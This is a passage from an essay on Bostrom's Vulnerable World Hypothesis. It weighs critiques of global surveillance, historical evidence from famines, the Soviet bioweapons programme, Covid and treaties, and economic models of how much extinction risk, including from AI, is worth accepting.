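The American economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in November 2018, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had never seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, though many people in technology were warning of this. He cited Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cited Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who found that nuclear bombs were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle and that the heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

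This is fair evidence against a gradual move towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against their sudden arrival, because a black ball would break the trend. Lethality per dollar also matters less if a weapon can be stolen, since, as a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, thieves don't pay for the bomb or the people who built it.

Other critics doubt that enough people would want to use such a technology. Terrorists who kill for a political purpose may respond to negotiation or compromise. People who want mass death for its own sake are much rarer, and they may be less competent. Causing a catastrophe already looks feasible in theory, yet nobody has done it, so perhaps it is harder than it looks or existing precautions work better than people think.

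The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence for both sides. It released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But its earlier attempts to spread biological agents, which a black ball technology would by definition have made easy, apparently killed nobody, even though the cult had plenty of money and trained scientists.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) is more worried by dangers that nobody knows about yet. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. By then, almost anyone could use a little oxygen and a strong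 spark to start a fire that might spread across the planet.

The story shows that a long period without disasters is poor evidence of safety when the missing ingredient is knowledge, though it doesn't show that Earth has a similar secret. Nielsen also points out that energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Nuclear weapons are hard to build because the right material is difficult to obtain and handle, and a discovery could make that easier.

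Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. In a friendly world, it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation close to inevitable, even without stronger policing. He sees a range of positions between the two. He says he believed in the friendly world for most of his life, but now doubts that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

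He would rather redesign liberal institutions, including markets, than create a world authority. The redesign would let people gain by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He mentions a possible tax on the harms that AI companies cause, and he sketches what he calls provably beneficial surveillance. He says he struggles with how to achieve any of this, and he thinks Bostrom and the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who champions defensive technology, have left the same problem unsolved.

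### Antidotes and the speed of invention

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok gives a more optimistic reason to think control unnecessary. He argues that balls in the urn can change one another's colour. For example, a cheap vaccine can make an engineered germ much less dangerous, so a civilisation that draws the vaccine first may never face a serious threat from the germ. He supposes that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own, in which case the danger comes only from drawing the balls in the wrong order.

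Tabarrok starts with an urn that contains one black ball and its antidote. A civilisation that draws neither will stagnate until a natural disaster ends it. One that draws both, in random order, has an even chance of dying or reaching technological maturity. If every century of survival has equal value, the gamble has the higher expected value when a mature civilisation would last more than twice as long as a stagnant one. A stagnant humanity might last a million years, like a typical mammal species, so a mature one would have to last more than two million. That may well be possible in a future that includes other planets, but people alive today would have to accept an even chance of destruction for the sake of people who may never exist.

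The essay then argues that progress on many fronts at once is safer. If people draw several balls together, the black ball and its antidote may come out at the same time. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50% chance of getting the antidote first. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that the two come out together is 9 in 99, so the chance of getting the antidote before or with the black ball rises to about 55%.

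Drawing several balls at once improves the chance of survival only slightly. The chance reaches about 75% only if people draw half the urn at once. If there are ten black balls, each with its own antidote, a civilisation that draws one ball at a time has about a 0.1% chance of drawing every antidote before its black ball. Drawing ten at a time barely helps. In this version of the model, where a single unprotected black ball is immediately fatal, a civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed at any realistic pace of drawing.

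Tabarrok therefore also considers cases in which people have some time to find the antidote. Speed is more useful here because, as in Deutsch's case for faster research, it shortens the wait for a defence. Doubling the pace of progress would shrink a 20-year gap between a dangerous technology and its antidote to 10 years. But faster progress might also spread the dangerous technology to more people, and if that doubled the yearly risk, it would cancel the benefit of the shorter wait.

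Readers of the essay made the more basic objection that discovering a technology is different from deploying it. A protective invention may have to work everywhere and all the time, but someone needs to use a dangerous one only once, in one place. Tabarrok's own example is technology that lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere, which he thinks would be less dangerous once people lived on many planets. Even if people discovered this and space travel on the same day, someone could ruin the Earth before anyone had built a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere.

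Covid-19 shows how long the delay can be. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but public vaccination did not begin in Britain and the United States until December, after more than a million people had died worldwide.

Tabarrok replied that much depends on relative costs. If it costs $5 to infect someone with an engineered virus, a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents might be an adequate antidote. He suggested defining an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both arrived together. This definition answers the objection, but it makes his main assumption much harder to believe. A vaccine now counts as an antidote only if people can make and distribute it before the germ spreads, and an attacker whose germ copies itself pays for only the first few infections.

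Tabarrok also thinks there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, and concludes that each black ball almost certainly has an antidote somewhere. That doesn't follow, because even a very large number of white balls may include none that counters a particular black ball. Some dangers might have no affordable defence at any level of technology. Bostrom allows for this possibility, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

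In the discussion that followed, some readers complained that Tabarrok had missed the point of a Type-1 vulnerability, because if vaccines and masks would solve the problem, the technology was never a black ball. He replied that a definition that rules out every remedy except surveillance makes surveillance necessary only in a trivial sense. Both sides are right about the logic, but neither the urn nor the antidote model can be used to determine whether any technology is in fact so dangerous that no defence could arrive in time.

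The antidote model does offer a good warning about regulation. A government that bans a whole field to avoid one black ball may also block the antidotes. Bans also tend to restrain law-abiding people most, so a ban on laser enrichment might stop companies that want to generate electricity while a hostile state carries on. Tabarrok would prefer governments to fund protective research, because a mistake there does less harm than a mistaken ban.

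### Would control work?

A world monitoring system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying technology whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed, which civilisation could survive. But if any one of the 8,000 could release a germ that ended civilisation, the same system would have almost no chance of stopping them all. To have a 99% chance of stopping everyone, it could miss no more than about one would-be attacker in 800,000.

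The example assumes that all 8,000 try and that their attempts are independent. If most never try, the requirement is less strict. Even so, the system would have to be most reliable against the technologies that give the strongest reason to build it.

False alarms could also put innocent people in prison. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters. As an alternative, he mentions requiring only people on a list of suspects to wear the tags. This would spare most innocent people but miss plotters the authorities had not suspected.

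Such a system could also fail from within, because someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would have a strong reason to join the surveillance service, especially if it had closed every other route. And if the system appeared to work for decades, people would probably spend less on vaccines, shelters and food reserves, so they would be badly prepared for its first failure. These risks are a good reason to keep several independent defences, but a weaker reason to reject surveillance altogether, since a government could in principle maintain the other defences too.

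### Would control lower the total risk?

Tabarrok's more serious objection is that a global surveillance state might increase the danger even if survival were all that mattered. To prevent catastrophes for centuries, the state would have to stay in power that long, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and scapegoat groups for its failures. It would also resist any invention that created a new class of rich and influential people, including inventions that might have countered the dangers. If 15% of the world's population resisted and the state killed them, the killings would meet Bostrom's definition of a devastation. States have come closer to killing on that scale than any private group has.

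The state would also want weapons that nobody else had. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking away, and his monitoring system depends on powerful AI. In Tabarrok's view, a world state would end up searching the urn for black balls, because the most destructive technologies would be the most useful for staying in control.

A defender can reply that a state with that much power wouldn't need to kill dissenters, because they couldn't threaten it. If automation had made everyone rich, it might have little use for scapegoats either. That is plausible, but people would depend entirely on the goodwill of a regime they couldn't remove. A better reply is that control could be temporary and cover only a few activities. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and nobody has described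 one for a world authority.

Tabarrok also distinguishes the power to solve a problem from the will to solve it. Many governments could end their fossil fuel subsidies, but they keep them because the beneficiaries are organised and the people who pay are not. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people, each of whom would notice even less. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make a safe first strike trivial to prevent, since it could forbid states to use the weapon. This is true of governance that is already effective, but Tabarrok objects that nobody knows how to make global governance effective.

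Bostrom concedes in a footnote that more policing or more global governance could, in theory, raise civilisation's total vulnerability. Leaders with better surveillance might, for example, make more foolish decisions about risky experiments. Neither he nor Tabarrok estimates how likely this is. Tabarrok shows that a world state would have an incentive to behave badly, but not how often it would do so.

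He also accepts more control than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks moderate international policing could reduce the most outstanding risks, as monitoring and agreements have done for nuclear weapons. Bostrom would start with laboratories and DNA suppliers. The two agree more about what to do next than about whether such measures could ever be enough.

### Collective suicide

Hanson complained that Bostrom had left out the less familiar dangers of strong governance. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he recalls worrying that a world government might decay, commit civilisational suicide or forbid people to settle other planets. He argues that if one government decides for everybody, a single self-destructive period could end the whole civilisation. A person whose mood changes every month, and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal, must get through a thousand months in a row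 to reach the age of 83. A civilisation that hopes to last for millions of years must get through far more changes of mood.

Small yearly risks add up, which is also why von Neumann's long sequence of correct decisions was so demanding. People would hardly notice a yearly risk of one in 10,000 over a century, but it would probably end a civilisation within 10,000 years.

There are few historical examples of a people destroying itself. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved, but a minority had refused to take part, and the Xhosa survived. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and transport, but Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials obstructed the order.

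In both cases, people limited the damage by disobeying. A world government that needed millions of human officials would keep some of this protection. A government that relied on machines to carry out its orders might lose it, and one that made disobedience impossible in order to catch every would-be bomber would lose it too.

The usual answer to Hanson is that governments change their minds more slowly than people do, because elections, courts and legislatures can delay a decision until the mood has passed. A stronger answer is that having many governments is only safer if each can destroy nobody but itself. If nine governments each had the same small yearly chance of ending civilisation, the total risk would be about nine times that of a single government with that chance. Hanson's argument is therefore much weaker against a world government that disarmed nine such states than against one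 that replaced harmless independent states.

### Fragile systems and a map of dangers

All these arguments assume that a catastrophe would start with a particular dangerous technology. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher David Manheim suggests that civilisation might collapse without one. As technology advances, societies come to depend on complex, interdependent systems, and competition rewards people for removing spare capacity. Eventually a failure in one system might bring down the rest. Manheim considers this a form of vulnerable world because continued development could make such a collapse inevitable.

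Suppose a civilisation relies on 50 systems, such as power, shipping and payments, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If any one failure brings down all the others, the chance of collapse within a century is over 99%. If the civilisation has enough spare capacity to survive one failure a year, but not two, the chance falls to about 11%.

Surveillance of individuals would not reduce this danger, since nobody needs to intend any harm. A central authority could help by requiring reserves that no company would pay for alone, but it could also make matters worse by putting the whole world on one standard system. Free competition produces variety but puts firms that keep expensive reserves at a disadvantage. On this hypothesis, the amount of spare capacity matters more than whether one authority or many are in charge.

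The Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković has proposed mapping dangerous technologies in advance. This would be impossible in the simplest urn model, because nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom himself relaxes that assumption by imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Even a rough map would let people delay a few dangerous lines of research and work on antidotes first. It would also reduce the need for general surveillance, since the authorities could watch particular materials and machines instead of everyone.

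Tabarrok, like Deutsch, doubts that anyone can see very far ahead. Nuclear weapons depended on quantum mechanics, but nobody would have marked quantum mechanics as dangerous when physicists were developing it. A map would probably be most useful for technologies only a few steps away, but these also leave the least time to prepare.

The map could itself be dangerous. Nielsen recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor told a journalist how few ingredients a crude nuclear bomb would need, but refused to describe the simplest method. A physicist who read the interview then worked through the design. No harm followed because plutonium was still hard to get, but for a true black ball the idea alone might be enough to cause harm. Nielsen also admits that scientists, including himself, find it very tempting to prove that such recipes exist.

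A public map would help attackers as well as defenders, but if it were secret, a small group would be deciding which research to stop, for reasons that nobody outside could check. A partial solution is to publish the precautions without the instructions for causing harm. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious sequence without explaining how someone might have used it, and outsiders can still test whether the company's checks work.

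## How centralised and free societies have handled catastrophe

No world authority has ever existed, so nobody can test directly whether one would prevent disasters or cause them. But governments with very different amounts of central power have faced famines, epidemics and laboratory accidents. Their records are some evidence of how concentrated power affects a society's ability to notice a disaster and stop it.

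### Famine

The best-known claim in this area is the Indian economist Amartya Sen's statement in *Development as Freedom* that no famine has ever taken place in a "functioning democracy", rich or poor (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy*, 2005). Sen credited a free press, which warns the government early that people are going hungry, and elections, which give it a reason to act.

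He mainly contrasts India and China. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes. Officials who feared punishment reported enormous harvests, and the state based the amount of grain it took on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1998) puts the deaths at close to 30 million, ten times as many as in the 1943 famine in British India, and says the government kept much the same policies for three years after they had failed. Other estimates range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

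The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that Chinese regions which produced more food per person had higher famine death rates. They argued that the state took too much grain from the most productive areas because it set quotas largely from past production and couldn't adjust them quickly when harvests fell. Any central authority could have this problem if it acts on figures from officials who are afraid of it.

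Sen's claim has exceptions. Critics point to Bihar in India in 1966–67 and to Malawi in 2002, where people starved under elected governments. Excluding these cases, on the grounds that the governments weren't functioning democracies or that too few people died to call it a famine, makes the claim nearly true by definition. Crooked Timber also cites Kenya, which avoided famine after independence without being a democracy, but this shows only that democracy isn't necessary for avoiding famine. A weaker version of the claim has better support. In a statistical study of famines between 1972 and 2000, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found that democracies had fewer famine deaths than autocracies, though they still had some.

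As Sen himself pointed out, the comparison with India also partly favours China, where life expectancy rose much faster even before the market reforms. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, which meant more deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. The Chinese state was better than India's at routine public health but much worse at stopping its own catastrophic mistake. Someone who wants to minimise deaths in an average decade might reasonably prefer the Chinese record, but the worst decade matters more for humanity's survival.

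### A banned weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a closed government can hide while it belongs to a treaty, and it makes the 1972 convention a mixed precedent for Joy's proposal. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the convention took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet leadership secretly decided, between about 1969 and 1972, to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering.

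The Soviet biological weapons programme involved five military sites and nearly 50 civilian institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former senior manager there, called the programme the largest and most advanced in the world. Western governments learned its full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

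The leadership's reasons for this are uncertain, because the documents are still secret and the scientists who later talked took no part in the highest decisions. Zilinskas thinks one reason was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists used the promise of weapons to get money for genetic engineering. Rivalry probably contributed too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises evidence that in the late 1960s the United States spread false hints of a secret programme of its own. These hints may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

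The programme had already had a fatal accident in the 1930s. Zilinskas recounts that a scientist named Abram Berlin unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. The government then moved his institute to an island far from the capital. Yet four decades later, it was running an anthrax facility inside Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people.

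In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from that facility. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Officials blamed contaminated meat, burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and put up posters warning people not to eat it. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened.

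The Soviet military's silence about the anthrax it released at Sverdlovsk in 1979 probably led to more deaths. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the release to 2 April and the first recorded illness to 4 April. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, by which time about 20 people had died. A prompt warning would have let doctors give antibiotics before anyone had symptoms, although nobody outside the military knows how soon it realised what it had released.

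The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and a list of families who had received compensation. They confirmed 66 deaths and mapped where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the week of the release. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometres long that started at the military facility. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

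Outsiders were essential to the discovery. After Western newspapers reported the outbreak in 1980, American intelligence analysts re-examined their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks, as the National Security Archive recounts. The official story still persisted for years. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, and Meselson and several colleagues who heard them thought it was plausible but needed more evidence. They could not investigate on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

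Democratic governments also hide information about accidents. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full inquiry report, which the public did not see for about 30 years. But officials stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms within days. The British government hid embarrassing information but still warned people about the danger, whereas the Soviet government concealed the danger. Two cases can't establish a general rule.

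### Covid-19

Autocracies reported fewer deaths than democracies during the pandemic, and many researchers at first inferred that governments able to lock people down quickly, without debate, had done better. Autocracies may also have reported fewer deaths because they were less honest about them, or because they had younger populations and did less testing.

Researchers can partly check the figures with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) compared this measure with official Covid deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. They allowed for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government. The table gives the estimated difference between a country at the top of their democracy scale and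 one at the bottom.

| Monthly deaths per 100,000 people, democracy compared with autocracy | 93 countries with reported death totals | All 158 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid deaths | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Excess deaths | −10.7 | −5.3 |
| Excess deaths minus official Covid deaths | −15.1 | −8.9 |

The last row shows the strongest result. Autocracies had a much larger gap than democracies between the deaths they attributed to Covid and the extra deaths that occurred. For a country of 50 million people, the gap is about 6,350 deaths a month larger at the least democratic end of the sample than at the most democratic end. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid deaths a day before mid-August 2021, and Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths. Weak health services also miss deaths, and although Neumayer and Plümper tried to allow for this, they can't prove that any particular government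 meant to deceive.

The evidence that democracies had fewer deaths is much weaker. In the 93-country sample, the 95% range for excess deaths runs from about 21 fewer in democracies to no difference, and in the larger sample it includes a modest advantage for autocracies. Neumayer and Plümper write that they are confident autocracies had no advantage. Their figures support that for the official statistics but don't firmly establish a democratic advantage.

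Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a stronger relationship in 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, compared with an average of 923. Political culture, which includes public confidence in democratic institutions, had the largest association. People who trust their government and one another may follow health advice more willingly, whatever powers the government has.

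Many autocracies don't publish good death statistics, so only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, and the study mostly compares better democracies with worse ones. The measure also counts deaths that had nothing to do with the virus. Armenia had the highest figure, 3,377 per million, but nearly 4,000 of its soldiers, or more than 1,200 per million people, died in a war that autumn.

Individual countries do not fit either account neatly. New Zealand and Australia, both democracies, closed their borders and had very few deaths. China also had very few deaths for almost three years, although police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease. In December 2022, after the period both studies cover, China abruptly dropped its restrictions before many old people had received enough vaccine doses. The government reported about 60,000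 hospital deaths for the next five weeks, and several outside estimates of deaths that winter are between one and two million.

Evidence from older epidemics weakly supports the same conclusion as the excess-death studies. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an analysis by The Economist that found lower average death rates in democracies during epidemics between 1960 and early 2020.

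### Cooperation between sovereign states

Countries can coordinate without concentrated power. Smallpox still infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign against the disease. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The WHO could not compel any state to take part. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led it. Health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which needed far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone.

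During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, some teams in South Asia vaccinated people against their will. The Soviet Union helped with the campaign while its military was developing the virus as a weapon, so its cooperation on health didn't make it trustworthy in other respects.

A later accident is good evidence for the learning argument. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. The British government held an inquiry and published the report. Laboratories around the world were already destroying or transferring their samples, and her death gave a strong reason to hurry. Governments learned from this small disaster to restrict access, and by the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus.

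The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The treaty restricted trade with states that stayed outside, and a fund set up in 1990 paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. For chemicals already on its list, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits for all members, including those that voted against, so states gave up a little sovereignty on one narrow subject.

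In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, were rising. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Eradicating smallpox and protecting the ozone layer were both easier than controlling weapons. Nearly every country gained from the end of smallpox, and companies could make substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals at a bearable price. A state that secretly kept using those chemicals gained little and threatened nobody's security. Bostrom's worse version of global warming resembles the ozone problem, so the Montreal Protocol is some evidence that treaties can handle such dangers. It provides almost no evidence about how to handle a technology that one person could use to kill millions, because nearly all the polluters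 were companies that governments could identify and fine.

### What people say they would give up

If people willingly gave up freedom for safety, the entitlement argument against a guardian would be weaker. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" for the health of the whole society. A score of 6 or more counted as willing.

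Early in the pandemic, 77% were willing on average, ranging from 42% in Japan to about 61% in the United States and 83% in China. Over the whole weekly survey, which did not include China, 57% would have suspended democratic procedures and given their leader more power, and 61% would have let the government control the media.

People were more demanding when Alsan and colleagues asked about particular policies. Respondents said how many of every 100 Covid deaths a policy would have to prevent before they would support it. The average was 49 for tracking infected people's phones, 55 for tracking everyone's and 52 for arresting people who left home without permission. But it was 43 for recommending that people stay at home, which restricts nobody, so respondents probably weren't weighing lives against liberties very precisely.

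Fear made people more willing to give up rights and suspend democratic procedures during the Covid pandemic. Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of one group how the virus spreads and how it could overwhelm hospitals. From this experiment they estimated that a large increase in health worries (one standard deviation) raises willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 percentage points. The information raised worry by only about an eighth of that amount, so it raised willingness by roughly two points. Using weekly changes in local Covid deaths, they also estimated that the same increase in worry raises willingness to suspend democratic procedures by about 23 points.

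Willingness also fell between March and June 2020 as infections and fear declined. Consent that people give when frightened is therefore a poor basis for control that continues afterwards, and Alsan and colleagues call for safeguards to ensure governments lift restrictions when a crisis ends.

People with the most to fear from a bad government were less willing to give up rights. The poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also much more reluctant. A majority could therefore vote for a guardian despite strong objections from the people the guardian would be most likely to mistreat.

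The survey was online and reached too few very poor people, and respondents in China may not have felt free to answer honestly. Nobody asked respondents whether they would accept permanent control, or control by a world authority, to avoid extinction.

### Whether emergency powers end

By 2023 nearly every government had lifted its Covid lockdowns and border closures. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had expired by March 2022. This is good evidence against the prediction that governments would never give up such powers.

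But lockdowns are a favourable case, because governments have their own reasons to end measures that are expensive, visible and unpopular. Less visible powers can last longer or spread to new uses. Singapore told its citizens that data from its contact-tracing system would be used only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that police could use it in criminal investigations. After public anger, parliament limited police use to serious crimes. France ended the state of emergency that followed the 2015 Paris attacks after two years, but only once parliament had put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The United States was still renewing its national emergency of September 2001 in 2025.

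A government can also replace one emergency with another. In March 2020 the Hungarian parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government later declared new states of emergency over Covid and, in May 2022, one over the war in Ukraine.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Some of this difference may reflect the crises themselves, since governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble. Even so, if an authority justified its powers by the danger of extinction, the emergency would have no obvious end, because the public would have no clear sign that the danger had passed, such as the fall in infections at the end of an epidemic.

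### From these disasters to extinction

None of these disasters came close to ending humanity. The Great Leap famine killed about 5% of China's population. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. Their scale matters for Sen's explanation, because elections discourage famine only if voters survive to punish the government. A free press can still warn of an extinction risk, but only if somebody recognises the danger beforehand.

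Countries also don't get their governments at random. Rich countries with honest officials and high trust are more likely to be democracies, and they would probably handle disasters better under many systems. The division of Korea is closer to an experiment. North Korea had a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, while South Korea had none. But the North also had a different economic system and had just lost Soviet aid, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of political freedom.

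A world authority would also lack the outside checks that Bostrom and Hook described, including the foreign newspapers, rival satellites and refuge for defectors that helped expose the Soviet programme. A world republic with a free press and independent courts might replace some of these checks, so the Soviet record is stronger evidence against a closed authority than against an open one. But the Soviet leadership built its weapons partly because it feared a rival, and a world authority would have none to fear. No past government has lacked both rivals and outside witnesses, so we can't tell from history which absence would matter more.

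## How much extinction risk the models accept, and for how long (2003–2026)

No historical disaster has come close to causing human extinction, so philosophers and economists have used models to estimate how much of that risk is worth accepting. In 2003, one philosopher calculated that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies waiting ten million years for better technology. The same philosopher's 2026 model implies a wait of about six months. The answers differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whose lives count and what people get in return for the risk.

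### Why delay looks cheap

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. On these assumptions, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is about as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing all of it. By the same arithmetic, a century of control that stopped all progress would be worth imposing if it cut existential risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

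But the same century of control would be a mistake if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny more than it reduced the chance of extinction. Bostrom's argument therefore removes the objection that control causes delay, but not the objection that it risks tyranny.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom again recommended his Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome. He offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. Someone who followed it strictly would prefer a free route to an acceptable future over an unfree one only if the free route were safer.

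The 2003 argument also depends on counting possible people as much as existing ones. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, not because it prevents others from existing. He estimates that extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That is a terrible loss, but comparable with the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing it would no longer override everything else. He adds that if technology might greatly lengthen existing people's lives, this view gives them a reason to develop it quickly.

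### Consumption against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long people should run a technology that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form in 2024, advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* for each year of use and carries an extinction risk of *δ* a year. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). People should keep going until

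*δ* × *v*(*c*) = *g*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of use and the right side is the gain. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 there and consumption per person is about $40,000.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with further consumption. How fast this happens depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and gets these results:

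| Curvature (*γ*) | Extinction risk per year of use | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | None | 0% |

When *γ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With *γ* at 2 and Jones's value of life, Americans already have six-sevenths of that limit, so even infinite consumption would not justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. With *γ* at 1, utility has no limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any such risk.

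In Jones's model, the length of the future does not affect how much extinction risk to accept. The technology makes everyone richer for as long as humanity lasts, so a longer future increases the gain and the loss equally. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, faster progress only brings good things forward, so a longer future makes delay matter less.

Making the technology safer can also raise the total risk that people accept. If control cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.5%, the best policy with *γ* at 1 would be to run the technology for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33% to 50%. With *γ* at 2, it would rise from about 4% to 5%. A guardian trying to minimise extinction risk would have to limit the use of the technology as well as make it safer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that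 spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

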